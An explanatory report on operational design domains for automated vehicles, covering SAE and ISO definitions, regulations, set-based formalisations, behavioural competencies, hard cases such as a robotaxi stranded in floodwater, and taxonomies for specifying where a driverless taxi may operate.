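# Operational design domain analysis for autonomous vehicles, and why existing safety tools do not support it

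## What an operational design domain is and why automated vehicles need one

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driving. These conditions usually include types of road, places, speeds, weather, light and traffic. For example, one ADS may be designed for divided highways in dry weather and another for a single parking garage. In this report, "autonomous vehicle" means a vehicle fitted with an ADS. The designers make no promise about how the vehicle will drive outside the ODD, so someone has to work out where the ODD ends and how to keep the vehicle inside it.

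Suppose a company designs a driverless taxi to operate on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, in rain up to a stated limit in millimetres per hour, and never in snow. The company can state this ODD in one sentence, but justifying it is much harder. It would have to explain why it chose that rain limit, decide whether sleet or day-old slush counts as snow, and determine how the taxi would measure rain while driving. Engineers have long-established methods and software for analysing hazards, but whether these tools help with such questions is disputed.

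### The driving task and the levels of automation

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. It defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating, braking, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel, which J3016 calls strategic.

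Someone who sees a snowstorm and leaves the car at home has made a strategic decision, and probably the most important safety decision of the day. Because the dynamic driving task excludes strategic decisions, an ADS could perform the entire task very well and still have no part in a decision of that kind. For the taxi, the company has to make the decision in advance, and it records that decision as "never in snow".

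J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no automation. A Level 1 system handles steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, while a human driver supervises constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task and counts as an ADS. A Level 3 system works only under defined conditions and needs a human ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also works only under defined conditions but does not need that human, and a Level 5 system works in all conditions in which people can drive. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. The invented taxi is at Level 4.

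### Driving without anyone to notice the weather

At Levels 1 and 2, a driver can make up for a badly chosen ODD. For example, a driver supervising cruise control slows down when fog thickens, whether or not the ODD includes fog.

At Level 3, a human is still expected to take over when the system asks. In one of J3016's examples, a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. It asks the human to take over, and the human steers around the wreckage. According to SAE, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request, which gives the human a little time.

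A Level 4 vehicle may have nobody aboard who can drive, so it must be able to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE International's examples, a driverless vehicle that fails in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. J3016 calls for this kind of response both when a system failure affects the driving and when the vehicle exits its ODD. A vehicle that leaves its ODD therefore needs the same kind of response as one that has broken down, even if all its components are working.

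Human drivers adjust to road conditions without being given numerical limits. For example, a driver slows down when the wipers can no longer keep up or the car ahead is throwing up more spray than before. Engineers who remove the driver have to replace this informal judgment with a written limit and some means of detecting that the vehicle has reached it.

### The SAE definition and its origin

J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a given driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Its examples, which are not exhaustive, include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. The taxi might require a kerb to be present and tramlines to be absent. The international standards body ISO publishes the same text under the number PAS 22736, and FAME's *Operational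 design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in the glossary of an EU-funded project, gives this wording as the current consensus. Rival definitions differ mainly over what an ODD should include.

The definition covers the conditions a system was designed for, whether or not anyone has shown the system to be safe in them. A company could write a broad ODD, test almost none of it, and still use the term correctly. The current edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes itself as a taxonomy and "not a safety standard". It is dated 20 September 2026 and replaces the April 2021 edition, from which the definition above comes. SAE has reworded the short descriptions of the levels to make their differences clearer. Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", is now automated driving under defined conditions "with human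 driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions of the levels.

The operational design domain (ODD) entered US public policy in September 2016 with the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* from NHTSA, the road safety agency within the US Department of Transportation (DOT). The department wanted manufacturers to document how they dealt with fifteen topics. One was the ODD, which a DOT fact sheet describes as how and where the vehicle "is supposed to function and operate". According to the National Law Review, the guidance suggested that manufacturers document the road types, geographic areas, speed range and environmental conditions for each system, and explain them in plain language in the owner's manual.

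*First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM), traces the SAE definition back to this American text. The two are clearly similar, but which borrowed from the other may be less clear, since SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an edition that added new supporting terms, came out in the same month as the federal policy. NHTSA revised its non-binding guidance in 2017 and, in a passage that DGITM quotes, described the ODD more simply as where and when an ADS is designed to operate. According to the industry consortium AVSC, the revision also set up a structure for voluntary safety self-assessments, in which developers could describe their systems to the public.

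### Who uses an ODD, and for what

Developers need the ODD first because it defines the conditions that the sensors and software must handle. If the taxi is to work at night, its designers cannot rely on cameras that need daylight. But developers also learn what the system can do by building it, and DGITM observes that the ODD is refined throughout validation. The taxi company's rain limit at launch will therefore probably differ from the one it set in the first month.

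The ODD defines what testers need to test. According to DGITM, one of its purposes is to set in advance the range of hazards a system should be able to handle, which testers then check with scenarios, which are descriptions of how events unfold on the road. A tester of the taxi would want scenarios with rain close to the limit, at night, at 50 km/h. They can leave out blizzards, though perhaps not the first minute of an unexpected snow shower.

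An operator planning a service in a particular city has to find out whether that city fits the vehicle's ODD. DGITM treat matching a general ODD to a specific route as a purpose in its own right, and ask for attributes detailed enough to allow the comparison. They also want each attribute to be one that the vehicle can measure and observe or, failing that, one that equipment or supervisors outside the vehicle can. For example, a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour is of little use to a taxi that has no way of estimating rainfall.

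Once a service is running, the software repeats the comparison for each trip. In *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, the lawyer Kizilirmak (2026) explains that before a robotaxi company's software accepts a booking, it checks whether the starting point, destination, route, weather and other relevant factors lie within the ODD. This check automates the strategic decision described earlier. Kizilirmak counts more than 8,000 robotaxis in commercial use in over 20 cities, in countries such as the United States and China.

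Safety engineers base nearly all their assumptions on the ODD, including how often the taxi will meet a pedestrian, how wet the road will be, and how fast the traffic behind it will be moving. A regulator then has to judge whether the resulting safety argument holds for the conditions the manufacturer has declared. If the manufacturer later raises its rain limit, someone has to find every analysis that depended on the old limit.

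### Harm from faults and harm from insufficient ability

Two international standards shape most of that safety work. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, because the system is not good enough for the situation.

Suppose the taxi is driving at 50 km/h on a wet night and a pedestrian steps into the road. The taxi does not brake. In the first telling, a fault in an electronic control unit has disabled the brakes. This belongs to ISO 26262, whose procedure for such cases is hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. Engineers combine a malfunction (no braking) with a driving situation (a pedestrian ahead on a city street) to get a hazardous event, and then rate the event on three scales:

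- severity, from S0 to S3, for how badly people could be hurt;
- exposure, from E0 to E4, for how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, for how well the driver or other people could still avert the harm.

The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D having the strictest development requirements. The standard gives the levels in a table, but when every rating is at least 1, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. The invented case is level D because its ratings add up to 10. A pedestrian could die (S3), pedestrians are a constant presence on city streets (E4), and there is no driver to reach for a handbrake (C3).

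The ODD affects that calculation. If the company confined its taxi to roads where pedestrians rarely appear, exposure might fall to E2 and the level to B, with no change to the brakes. An engineer who misunderstands the ODD will get the wrong level and may never find out.

In the second version of the accident, the brakes and every other part work. Headlights glare off the wet asphalt, the pedestrian is wearing a dark coat, and the taxi's perception software does not recognise a person. ISO 21448 applies to this case. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk when the system works as built but its abilities fall short. Here, the software is poor at picking out dark figures against glare. The rain and the reflections are the triggering condition, which is the external condition that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour. The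 same weakness might do no harm for years if the taxi drove only on dry afternoons.

The company could improve the perception software. It could also leave the software alone and restrict the ODD, either by lowering the rain limit or by excluding wet nights. Because changing the ODD can address a SOTIF problem, SOTIF work and ODD work are hard to separate. A triggering condition that the engineers have overlooked may remain inside the ODD, since nobody had a reason to exclude it.

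### What the law requires manufacturers to state

US guidance from 2016 and 2017 encouraged manufacturers to document an ODD. Later rules required it for approval, but in different ways.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-like roads while a human stays available. The regulation sets outer boundaries, including a top speed that was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h. The ODD is the set of specific conditions within those boundaries for which the manufacturer has designed the system. The regulation's definition, which DGITM reproduce, lists conditions such as weather, traffic, infrastructure and speed range. Unlike SAE, the regulation also requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk to its occupants and other road users within its declared ODD, so a manufacturer that declares a wider ODD must meet this requirement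 in more conditions.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, which would include the invented taxi. The manufacturer must establish the conditions of the ODD with measurable limits, so "moderate rain" would not be enough. The ADS must recognise when those conditions no longer hold.

A German act of 2021 permits driverless Level 4 vehicles in principle. According to Kizilirmak, a commercial service needs a vehicle permit, an approved operating area, registration for road use, and a licence to carry passengers. The manufacturer must also supply a system description and an operating manual. An operating area is a stretch of public road on a map, so it is not an ODD, and someone has to show that the vehicle suits it. According to DGITM, a French decree of the same year similarly distinguishes the conditions a system was designed for from the particular routes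 it will run on.

The newest and broadest rules are not yet in force. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to the vehicle categories listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer will need an audited safety management system and must show that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk. The ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it once it is on the road. The regulation relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough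 for a stated use in a stated environment. For an ADS that environment is the ODD, so a vague ODD would make the safety case vague too.

In early December 2026 the regulation is still a draft, and countries can object until the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) circulated the text as draft Regulation No. 185, in a notice dated 30 July 2026, to the countries that are party to the underlying agreement. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day. UN News had expected it to enter into force within about a month, but the formal procedure is slower.

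## What belongs inside the domain, and how it differs from related ideas

Imprecise terms can lead to a vague ODD. FAME's European glossary lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms for ODD. The three terms mean different things, and someone who confuses them can easily miss that a vehicle is unsuited to the city it works in.

The operational domain, the widest of these ideas, covers the real conditions a vehicle may meet, whether or not anyone designed the vehicle for them. The ODD is the part of the operational domain for which engineers designed a particular ADS. The target operational domain consists of the conditions in the place and service where an operator wants to deploy, and the current operational domain consists of the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO 34503 (2023) explains that an ODD specifies a system, whereas a target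 operational domain describes an environment in which various systems will have to work. For example, companies that want to run taxis in San Francisco face much the same streets and weather, but each has its own ODD.

### The domains as sets

Working at the German Aerospace Center, Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, expressed most of these ideas as sets. He starts from a list of attributes, each with the values it may take. Suppose there are only two: road type, which may be city street or motorway, and road surface, which may be dry, wet or snowy. The operational domain $O$ contains every combination of one value from each, so here it has six members. In general, if the possible values of $n$ attributes form the sets $V_1$ to $V_n$, then

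$$O = V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_n.$$

An ODD specification is a collection of statements about these attributes. For the taxi, it might read "road type is city street, and road surface is not snowy". The ODD, $D$, contains the members of $O$ for which the specification is true, so $D \subseteq O$. In this case, the members are (city street, dry) and (city street, wet). Shakeri separates the ODD from its specification because a short specification can describe an infinite ODD. If rainfall in millimetres per hour becomes an attribute, the taxi's ODD has infinitely many members, but the company can still specify it in a few lines.

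This also shows why "ODD taxonomy" is the wrong name for the ordered list of attributes from which a company writes its ODD, although standards bodies still use the name. As Shakeri points out, the list classifies the operational domain. It defines $O$ and stays the same when a company replaces its cameras, whereas the ODD may change. The mistake could affect testing, because ISO wants some tests to take place outside the ODD, and Shakeri knew of a method for generating scenarios from an ODD but of none that started from the attributes of the whole operational domain.

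A real specification will leave some attributes out. By default, Shakeri allows every value of an unmentioned attribute, which he calls the permissive assumption. Under this rule, a company that never mentions floodwater has included it in its ODD. A company that prefers the opposite default has to state it.

### Comparing the taxi with a city and with the moment

Suppose the taxi's rain limit is 10 mm/h, and the operator wants to work in a city with summer cloudbursts of 60 mm/h and a few snowy days each winter. Call the target operational domain $T$. Before deployment, the operator would like to show that

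$$T \subseteq D,$$

meaning that the taxi's designers have provided for everything the city will throw at it. Here they have not. The remainder, $T \setminus D$, contains all the snow and the heavier rain.

ISO is confusing on this point. In one short clause, it states that the target domain will often be a superset of the ODD, that the ODD can generally be expected to be a superset of the target domain, and that either may be true. One way to reconcile these statements is to read the first as a description of real cities and the second as a requirement for deployment. When $D$ does not cover $T$, engineers can widen $D$ by improving the taxi, or the operator can shrink $T$ by suspending the service on snowy days. Neither is likely to bring all of $T$ inside $D$, because snow can start in the middle of a trip. For the conditions that remain outside $D$, ISO asks for risk mitigation, an objectively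 defined boundary and fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle crosses it.

A single trip needs a narrower check. Shakeri defines a "local operational domain", which can be written $L(t, x, y)$, as the attribute values at time $t$ and position $(x, y)$. Before accepting a booking, the software should establish that $L(t, x, y) \in D$ for every point on the route at the time the taxi will pass it, which requires a forecast. During the trip, the current operational domain $c$ is simply $L$ for the present time and place, and the condition is

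$$c \in D \quad \text{at every moment while the ADS is driving.}$$

The taxi can safely leave $T$ as long as it stays inside $D$. For example, a diversion may take it through a tunnel that the operator forgot to include in $T$. If the ODD covers tunnels, the taxi can carry on, and the operator should correct its description of the city. Conditions outside both sets are more worrying, because the designers did not provide for them and the operator did not expect them.

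The formula also has some less obvious difficulties. Shakeri takes the attribute values at the vehicle's own coordinates, so the definition, read literally, excludes a pedestrian thirty metres ahead. ISO's wording, the "immediate vicinity" of the ADS, is looser but closer to what a driver needs. The taxi can also only estimate $c$ from its sensors, and Shakeri leaves measurement error to later work.

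### Whether speed and the vehicle's condition belong in the ODD

The taxi's ODD included a top speed of 50 km/h. Researchers disagree about whether an ODD should include the vehicle's own behavior, such as its speed, along with external conditions such as rain.

In 2018 Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo in Canada took the broad view that an ODD may limit the environment, the system's behaviour and the state of the vehicle. Osborne and Hawkins of the University of York report and reject this view in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*. They argue that such limits are safety requirements, and that an ODD should contain no traces of requirements.

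They reason that engineers should first describe the environment, then analyse what could go wrong in it, and derive the requirements from that analysis. An engineer who writes "at most 30 km/h in rain" into the description has set a requirement before doing the analysis that should produce it. Other people may then treat the limit as a fact about the environment and never check whether 30 km/h is slow enough.

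Osborne and Hawkins also think that the term ODD has become too muddled to rely on. They list six published definitions, which range from everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road to the domain in which it can operate safely. They instead propose an "operational domain model" for every kind of autonomous system. The operational part covers when and for how long the system works, plus any restrictions from the customer, such as keeping an office package-delivery robot out of stairways and toilets. The domain part covers weather, light, objects and application-specific features such as roads. The model is a diagram of both parts.

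Engineers would use the model alongside two other descriptions, one of what the system can do autonomously and one of the scenarios it will go through. They would derive a speed limit by analysing all three together. The model starts out coarse, and under York's iterative method, engineers add detail only when an analysis requires it. For example, the first draft may contain just "moisture", because nobody yet knows whether water on the floor or water on a lens will cause the problem.

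Official usage supports the broad view, since UN Regulation 157 and the US guidance both include speed range. The British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), requires the vehicle's own speed as an attribute. It also lets companies add abilities such as changing lanes or turning left, which might help them describe a vehicle whose abilities have been reduced by a fault or bad weather. In one of Khastgir's examples, an ADS may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. It would be awkward to split this rule between separate documents. The German research organisation Fraunhofer also counts "system restrictions" and supported speeds as part of the ODD.

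Governments have not agreed either. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition* reproduces their comments on a draft definition. China wanted the ODD to cover only the external environment, with a different term for all conditions together, while the United Kingdom counted maximum speed among the ODD's parameters. Shakeri's own paper is inconsistent, since he defines the operational domain as attributes of the physical surroundings but gives an example of an ODD that limits the vehicle to 60 km/h.

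Suppose the taxi drifts up to 52 km/h. If speed is an ODD attribute, the taxi has left its ODD and should seek a minimal risk condition, which is unnecessary because it only has to slow down. If the limit is a requirement, the taxi slows down and the company has a defect to investigate. Osborne and Hawkins's view that the limit is a requirement is stronger here, because the vehicle can correct its own speed but can only respond to the rain.

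However, some people outside the company need to know the vehicle's top speed. A taxi that cannot exceed 50 km/h is a hazard on a road where traffic moves at 80 km/h, and a city official choosing routes should know about that limit. ISO names insurers, regulators and local governments among the possible users of an ODD, and they might never see the company's internal requirements.

The vehicle's condition is harder to exclude from the domain. In an example from Osborne and Hawkins, a robot is effectively blind when light is at or below 11 lux and the lighting and infrared camera have both failed. Darkness alone would not blind it, so a test based only on the surroundings would give the wrong answer. Osborne and Hawkins accept that system faults, alone or combined with environmental conditions, can take a robot outside its operational domain model. They therefore need the vehicle's state to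 decide whether the robot is still inside the domain, even though they removed it from the description of the environment.

As a compromise, the ODD could contain only environmental conditions, with the vehicle's state $s$ determining which set of them applies. A taxi with no faults has the full ODD, $D$, while a taxi with a failed camera has a smaller set $D(s) \subset D$, called its restricted operational domain. An annex to ISO's standard partly does this by using a separate term, "operational design conditions", for an ODD with vehicle-internal aspects added.

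Czarnecki's practice may also be closer to York's than the disagreement suggests. The University of Waterloo's *WISE Drive*, a framework built from his reports, places its ODD taxonomy under its road environment specification and handles driving-behaviour requirements separately. It probably matters most that engineers can tell which entries describe the world and which restrict the vehicle, and can trace one to the other.

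### What the vehicle must do inside the domain

A taxi that sits still at a green light may be well inside its ODD, but it is driving badly. Engineers describe good driving with a separate concept, behavioural competence.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), of the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, start from this distinction in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*: an ODD describes where a system may operate but does not prescribe what it must demonstrably do there. They build up the missing description in steps. Applying the brake is a manoeuvre, a physical action with no goal. Changing lanes to avoid an obstacle is a behaviour, because it has a goal. It becomes a competency when engineers add ODD conditions and a standard of performance, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds.

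They list 21 example competencies: eight for highways, eight for cities and five for hubs, the facilities where vehicles queue and dock. For each, engineers would specify what triggers it, when it begins and ends, what the vehicle must detect, how to measure success, and how conditions change what the vehicle must do. In an unprotected left turn, for example, the vehicle should wait for a larger gap in oncoming traffic when visibility is poor. Combining a competency with particular ODD conditions produces a set of related test scenarios. One of their examples is a lane change at night in the rain, on a slippery road, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane.

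SAE's *J3164* (2023) had already made this division by offering a separate vocabulary for the behaviours and manoeuvres of an ADS and their relation to ODD elements, though only for routine operation. *System and ODD descriptions and their consequences for Vehicle Safety* (Kuhn, Thonhofer and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to merging behaviour with the ODD, since it treats the ODD as a language for describing what a system can do. An ODD can do this only in part. "Rain up to 10 mm/h" means that the taxi should cope with such rain, but it doesn't specify a stopping distance or a rule for passing a cyclist in the wet.

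*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) proposes three separate descriptions: the ODD, a specification of the desired behaviour, and the competencies that explain why the system can behave that way. Engineers would have to revise them together, because a change to the ODD may require new behaviour, and the ODD may have to shrink if a behaviour proves too difficult.

Their hypothetical example shows why the separation is useful. An automated vehicle passes a row of parked cars on a city street, and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The ODD includes this kind of street, parked cars and pedestrians, so the vehicle is still inside its ODD. But it is going too fast to stop, because its designers never specified hidden areas from which a person might emerge. Nolte and colleagues would add such areas to the vehicle's model of the world, define a competency for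 responding to hidden road users, and require training data with the hidden areas labelled.

Let $S$ be the set of conditions in which the taxi drives safely enough. (This is a simplification, since safety also depends on how events unfold.) The safety case has to show that $D \subseteq S$, but the hidden pedestrian is in $D$ and not in $S$. Some definitions make this failure impossible to express because they define the ODD as the domain in which a vehicle can operate safely. $D$ and $S$ are then the same set, and every crash would show that the vehicle had been outside its ODD. SAE's definition avoids this problem because it refers only to the conditions the system is designed for.

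### Five hard cases

If an event counts as an exit from the ODD, the remedy is to revise the boundary, better detect when the vehicle crosses it, or change where and when vehicles are sent. If it counts as a failure inside the ODD, engineers have to make the vehicle drive better or give up part of the domain. A manufacturer has some reason to prefer calling the event an exit, because rules such as UN Regulation 157 tie its safety duty to the ODD it has declared.

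Floodwater on an approved route is a recent example. On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded several parts of San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, describes a Waymo robotaxi that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few passable lanes. According to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, several of the company's vehicles caused traffic jams because they could not navigate flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service across the Bay Area. The pause began at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet.

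A street on the approved map may still be outside the domain in some conditions. Khastgir lists flooded roadways and standing water as separate surface conditions, so a company can exclude either. In one of his examples, a trial at London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park excluded flooded surfaces and allowed standing water in "small depths only", so someone has to decide what depth counts as small.

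If the taxi's ODD excludes floods, Oak Street was outside the ODD once the water rose. The taxi was right to stop but did so in a bad place, which the engineers responsible for its fallback manoeuvres would have to fix. The operator would also have to consider withdrawing its vehicles sooner. If the specification never mentions floodwater, the flood is inside the ODD under the permissive assumption, and the engineers are responsible for building a taxi that can assess the water and find a way round it. An outsider who hasn't seen Waymo's written ODD cannot tell which case applies to the Oak Street car.

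A rainfall limit would not reliably exclude flooded streets either, since a blocked drain can flood a street in light rain. Osborne and Hawkins similarly recommend monitoring loss of friction and obscured sensors directly, and not necessarily the rain that causes them.

Failing to obey a police officer directing traffic is a better candidate for a failure inside the ODD. A company could try to exclude officers who give hand signals, but the taxi would have to recognise the signals to know that it had left its ODD, and that is already much of what it needs to do to obey them. It would also stop where the officer is trying to keep traffic moving. A taxi that ignores the officer therefore lacks a competency that its developers have to supply. If the company insists on the exclusion, the operator would have to find out about parades and football matches and route the taxis around them. The otherwise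 sensible list from Shinde and colleagues includes traffic signals and emergency vehicles but has no entry for a person directing traffic, even though this is an ordinary event.

ISO separates an ODD, which describes operating conditions, from a scenario, which also describes how other road users behave. The taxi's ODD includes pedestrians, so a pedestrian walking backwards along the middle of the road is an unusual scenario inside that ODD. A company that restricted its ODD to pedestrians who behave normally would be shifting its risk onto people who never agreed to the restriction.

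*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) suggests a limit to what the taxi has to handle. If a condition is reasonably foreseeable and a skilful, alert and unimpaired human could handle it, the automated vehicle should handle it at least as safely. What is foreseeable depends on the place. Czarnecki notes that people riding on the roofs of vehicles may be fairly common in parts of South-East Asia and Africa but are an oddity in Europe. The operator has to tell the developers what people do in the target city, and the developers have to specify how the taxi responds.

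Whether a dirty sensor takes a vehicle outside its ODD depends on what the ODD can contain. Suppose mud covers a taxi's main camera on a dry, bright afternoon. On the broad view, the ODD can require a clean camera, so the taxi has left it. If the ODD contains only the environment, the taxi is still inside it but has a degraded component. The taxi may have to seek a minimal risk condition either way, but the classification can affect how people try to prevent the problem from recurring. Those who call it an exit may look for muddy roads to avoid, while those who call it a degraded component will look at lens washers, cleaning schedules and camera placement. Mud is a normal part of driving, so the second approach seems more likely to solve the problem, though an operator may still need both if the route passes a building site.

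The last case is an object that nobody listed, such as a garden trampoline that the wind has blown into the road. It is inside the ODD under the permissive assumption and outside if the company chose the opposite default. But the taxi can act on the opposite default only if it notices the object, and then it should simply avoid hitting it. Khastgir adds a rule that a company using a broad attribute must comply with everything that falls under it, mentioned or not, so a company that permits animals has accepted a loose horse as well as a cat.

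Longer lists help. Czarnecki's catalogue contains 347 hazardous conditions, including water surging through a manhole. He found about a hundred by systematically combining words such as "exploding" or "unsecured" with elements of the road environment, and the rest by searching and analysing recordings of real traffic. But no list will be complete, so a taxi needs some general ability to keep clear of solid things it cannot name. Osborne and Hawkins likewise begin by requiring only that a robot detect objects and keep a safe distance, and they leave out classification until an analysis shows it is needed. If the taxi hits the trampoline, its developers have to improve that general ability, because adding "no trampolines" to the ODD would not fix the problem.

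## Taxonomies and formal languages for writing the domain down

Whether fog, floodwater or a loose trampoline lies inside the taxi's ODD depends on what the company wrote down and on how readers should treat anything it left out. Engineers may disagree about whether "city streets in fair weather" includes drizzle, and the phrase gives no rule for conditions or objects it doesn't mention.

A taxonomy breaks such a phrase into attributes that someone can check one at a time. "Fair weather" becomes rainfall, snowfall, wind, fog and light, while "city streets" becomes road type, lane width, junctions, surface and so on. For each attribute, the company chooses permitted values from a list (dry, wet, icy) or sets a permitted range (0 to 10 mm/h). An operator can then compare a street or a forecast with the ODD.

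### The British and international taxonomies

PAS 1883, which Khastgir wrote for the British Standards Institution (BSI), sorts the domain's attributes under three headings. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are weather, light, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, and connectivity (radio links and satellite positioning). Dynamic elements are whatever moves, including other traffic, animals and the vehicle itself. Each heading branches several times. For example, "icy" is a surface condition, which falls under drivable area, within scenery.

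Khastgir's road types are motorways, radial roads, distributor roads, minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space. "City street" is not among them, so the taxi company has to decide which types it means. If it chooses distributor and minor roads, it excludes the busy radial roads into the city centre, which a reader of "city street" would probably have included.

Khastgir requires rainfall to be given in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area over which it was averaged. The period can determine whether a shower is within the taxi's limit of 10 mm/h. If it rains at 60 mm/h for five minutes and then stops, the hourly average is 5 mm/h, which is within the limit, but the one-minute average reaches 60 mm/h, six times the limit.

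Companies may also use named bands for rainfall. Light rain is below 2.5 mm/h, moderate rain goes up to 7.6, heavy rain up to 50 and violent rain up to 100, and anything above that is a cloudburst. The taxi's limit of 10 mm/h falls near the bottom of the heavy band, so if the company wrote "heavy rain", it would accept up to 50 mm/h, five times as much as it intended. Snowfall has no such figures because it is hard to measure. Khastgir grades it by how far a person can see, with heavy snow starting when visibility drops below 500 metres.

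ISO 34503, the international standard *Road Vehicles* (2023), grew out of the British PAS 1883 and keeps its three headings. Many of the changes are additions, such as port zones, blurred lane markings and snowbanks at the edge of the road. The larger change is that ISO 34503 also sets requirements for how to write an ODD, which PAS 1883 left open. These requirements cover inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. A boundary may also involve time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

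Under one of ISO's rules, if an ODD names a zone, everything inside the zone belongs to the ODD unless the company explicitly excludes it. The taxi company could easily overlook this and, by naming the city centre, include every tram crossing, tunnel and cobbled lane there.

BSI withdrew Khastgir's edition of PAS 1883 on 25 March 2025. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) presents the new edition as a guide to applying the ISO standard, with the superseded content removed. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide includes detailed examples of how wind and rain vary over space and time, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users.

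### Lists made for other purposes

AVSC, the industry consortium, published its own lexicon in 2020 to help developers describe their ODDs in the same words. The aim was that a city official reading descriptions from two companies would not have to guess whether they mean the same thing by "light rain" or "work zone". Such a lexicon helps people communicate, but it does not require a developer to fill in every attribute.

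The six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, served a different purpose. The project developed methods for testing automated driving on motorways, so it needed a way to describe test scenarios. Its layers are:

1. the road's shape and surface;
2. roadside infrastructure such as signs and barriers;
3. temporary changes to the first two, such as roadworks;
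4. vehicles and other movable objects, with their manoeuvres;
5. weather and light;
6. digital information, such as radio messages and map data.

A tester can change one layer and leave the others alone. For example, the tester may run a scenario in which a lorry cuts in ahead of the car beside roadworks, first in dry weather and then in rain. The lorry's manoeuvre is part of the fourth layer. An ODD would normally include lorries but not the manoeuvre, so someone who copies all six layers into an ODD will mix operating conditions with events.

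The two arrangements also classify some of the same facts differently. PEGASUS gives connectivity and roadworks a separate layer each, while ISO treats connectivity as an environmental condition and roadworks as part of scenery. This causes no problems for human readers, but software that matches ODDs to test scenarios needs a table to translate between the two.

### Attributes that nobody mentioned

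No company will assign a value to everything. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from a British project to build a database of test scenarios, describes two ways to handle what is left unspecified. A restrictive definition lists what is allowed and excludes everything else from the ODD. A permissive definition lists what is forbidden and includes everything else, as under Shakeri's permissive assumption.

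For features in the taxonomy, the choice between a restrictive and a permissive definition is mostly a matter of convenience. If the taxonomy has 26 features, A to Z, a company can allow C to Y or forbid A, B and Z, and Connected Places Catapult shows that both versions lead to the same search of the scenario database. The choice matters more for things that the taxonomy doesn't contain, such as the trampoline. A restrictive definition excludes them. Under a permissive definition, Connected Places Catapult treats their status as undefined, which is more cautious than assuming that they are inside the domain.

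The restrictive rule fits SAE's definition better, since engineers can hardly have designed a system specifically for something they never thought of. But applied strictly, it might mean the taxi is never inside its ODD, because almost any street contains some object that no taxonomy lists. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, combines the two rules in a workable way. An attribute that nobody mentions is outside the ODD, but a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, as it does for Khastgir and ISO, unless the author narrows it. For example, a farmer who allows tractors can limit them to those under 200 kW. Under this combined rule, fog would be outside the taxi's ODD if nobody mentioned it, but "rainfall" without a limit would include cloudbursts.

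The terms "permissive" and "restrictive" are easy to mix up. Connected Places Catapult reverses its own definitions in one paragraph, giving "motorways only" as an example of permissive language and "not dirt roads" as an example of restrictive language. Stating an ODD's rule in a full sentence would be safer than relying on either word.

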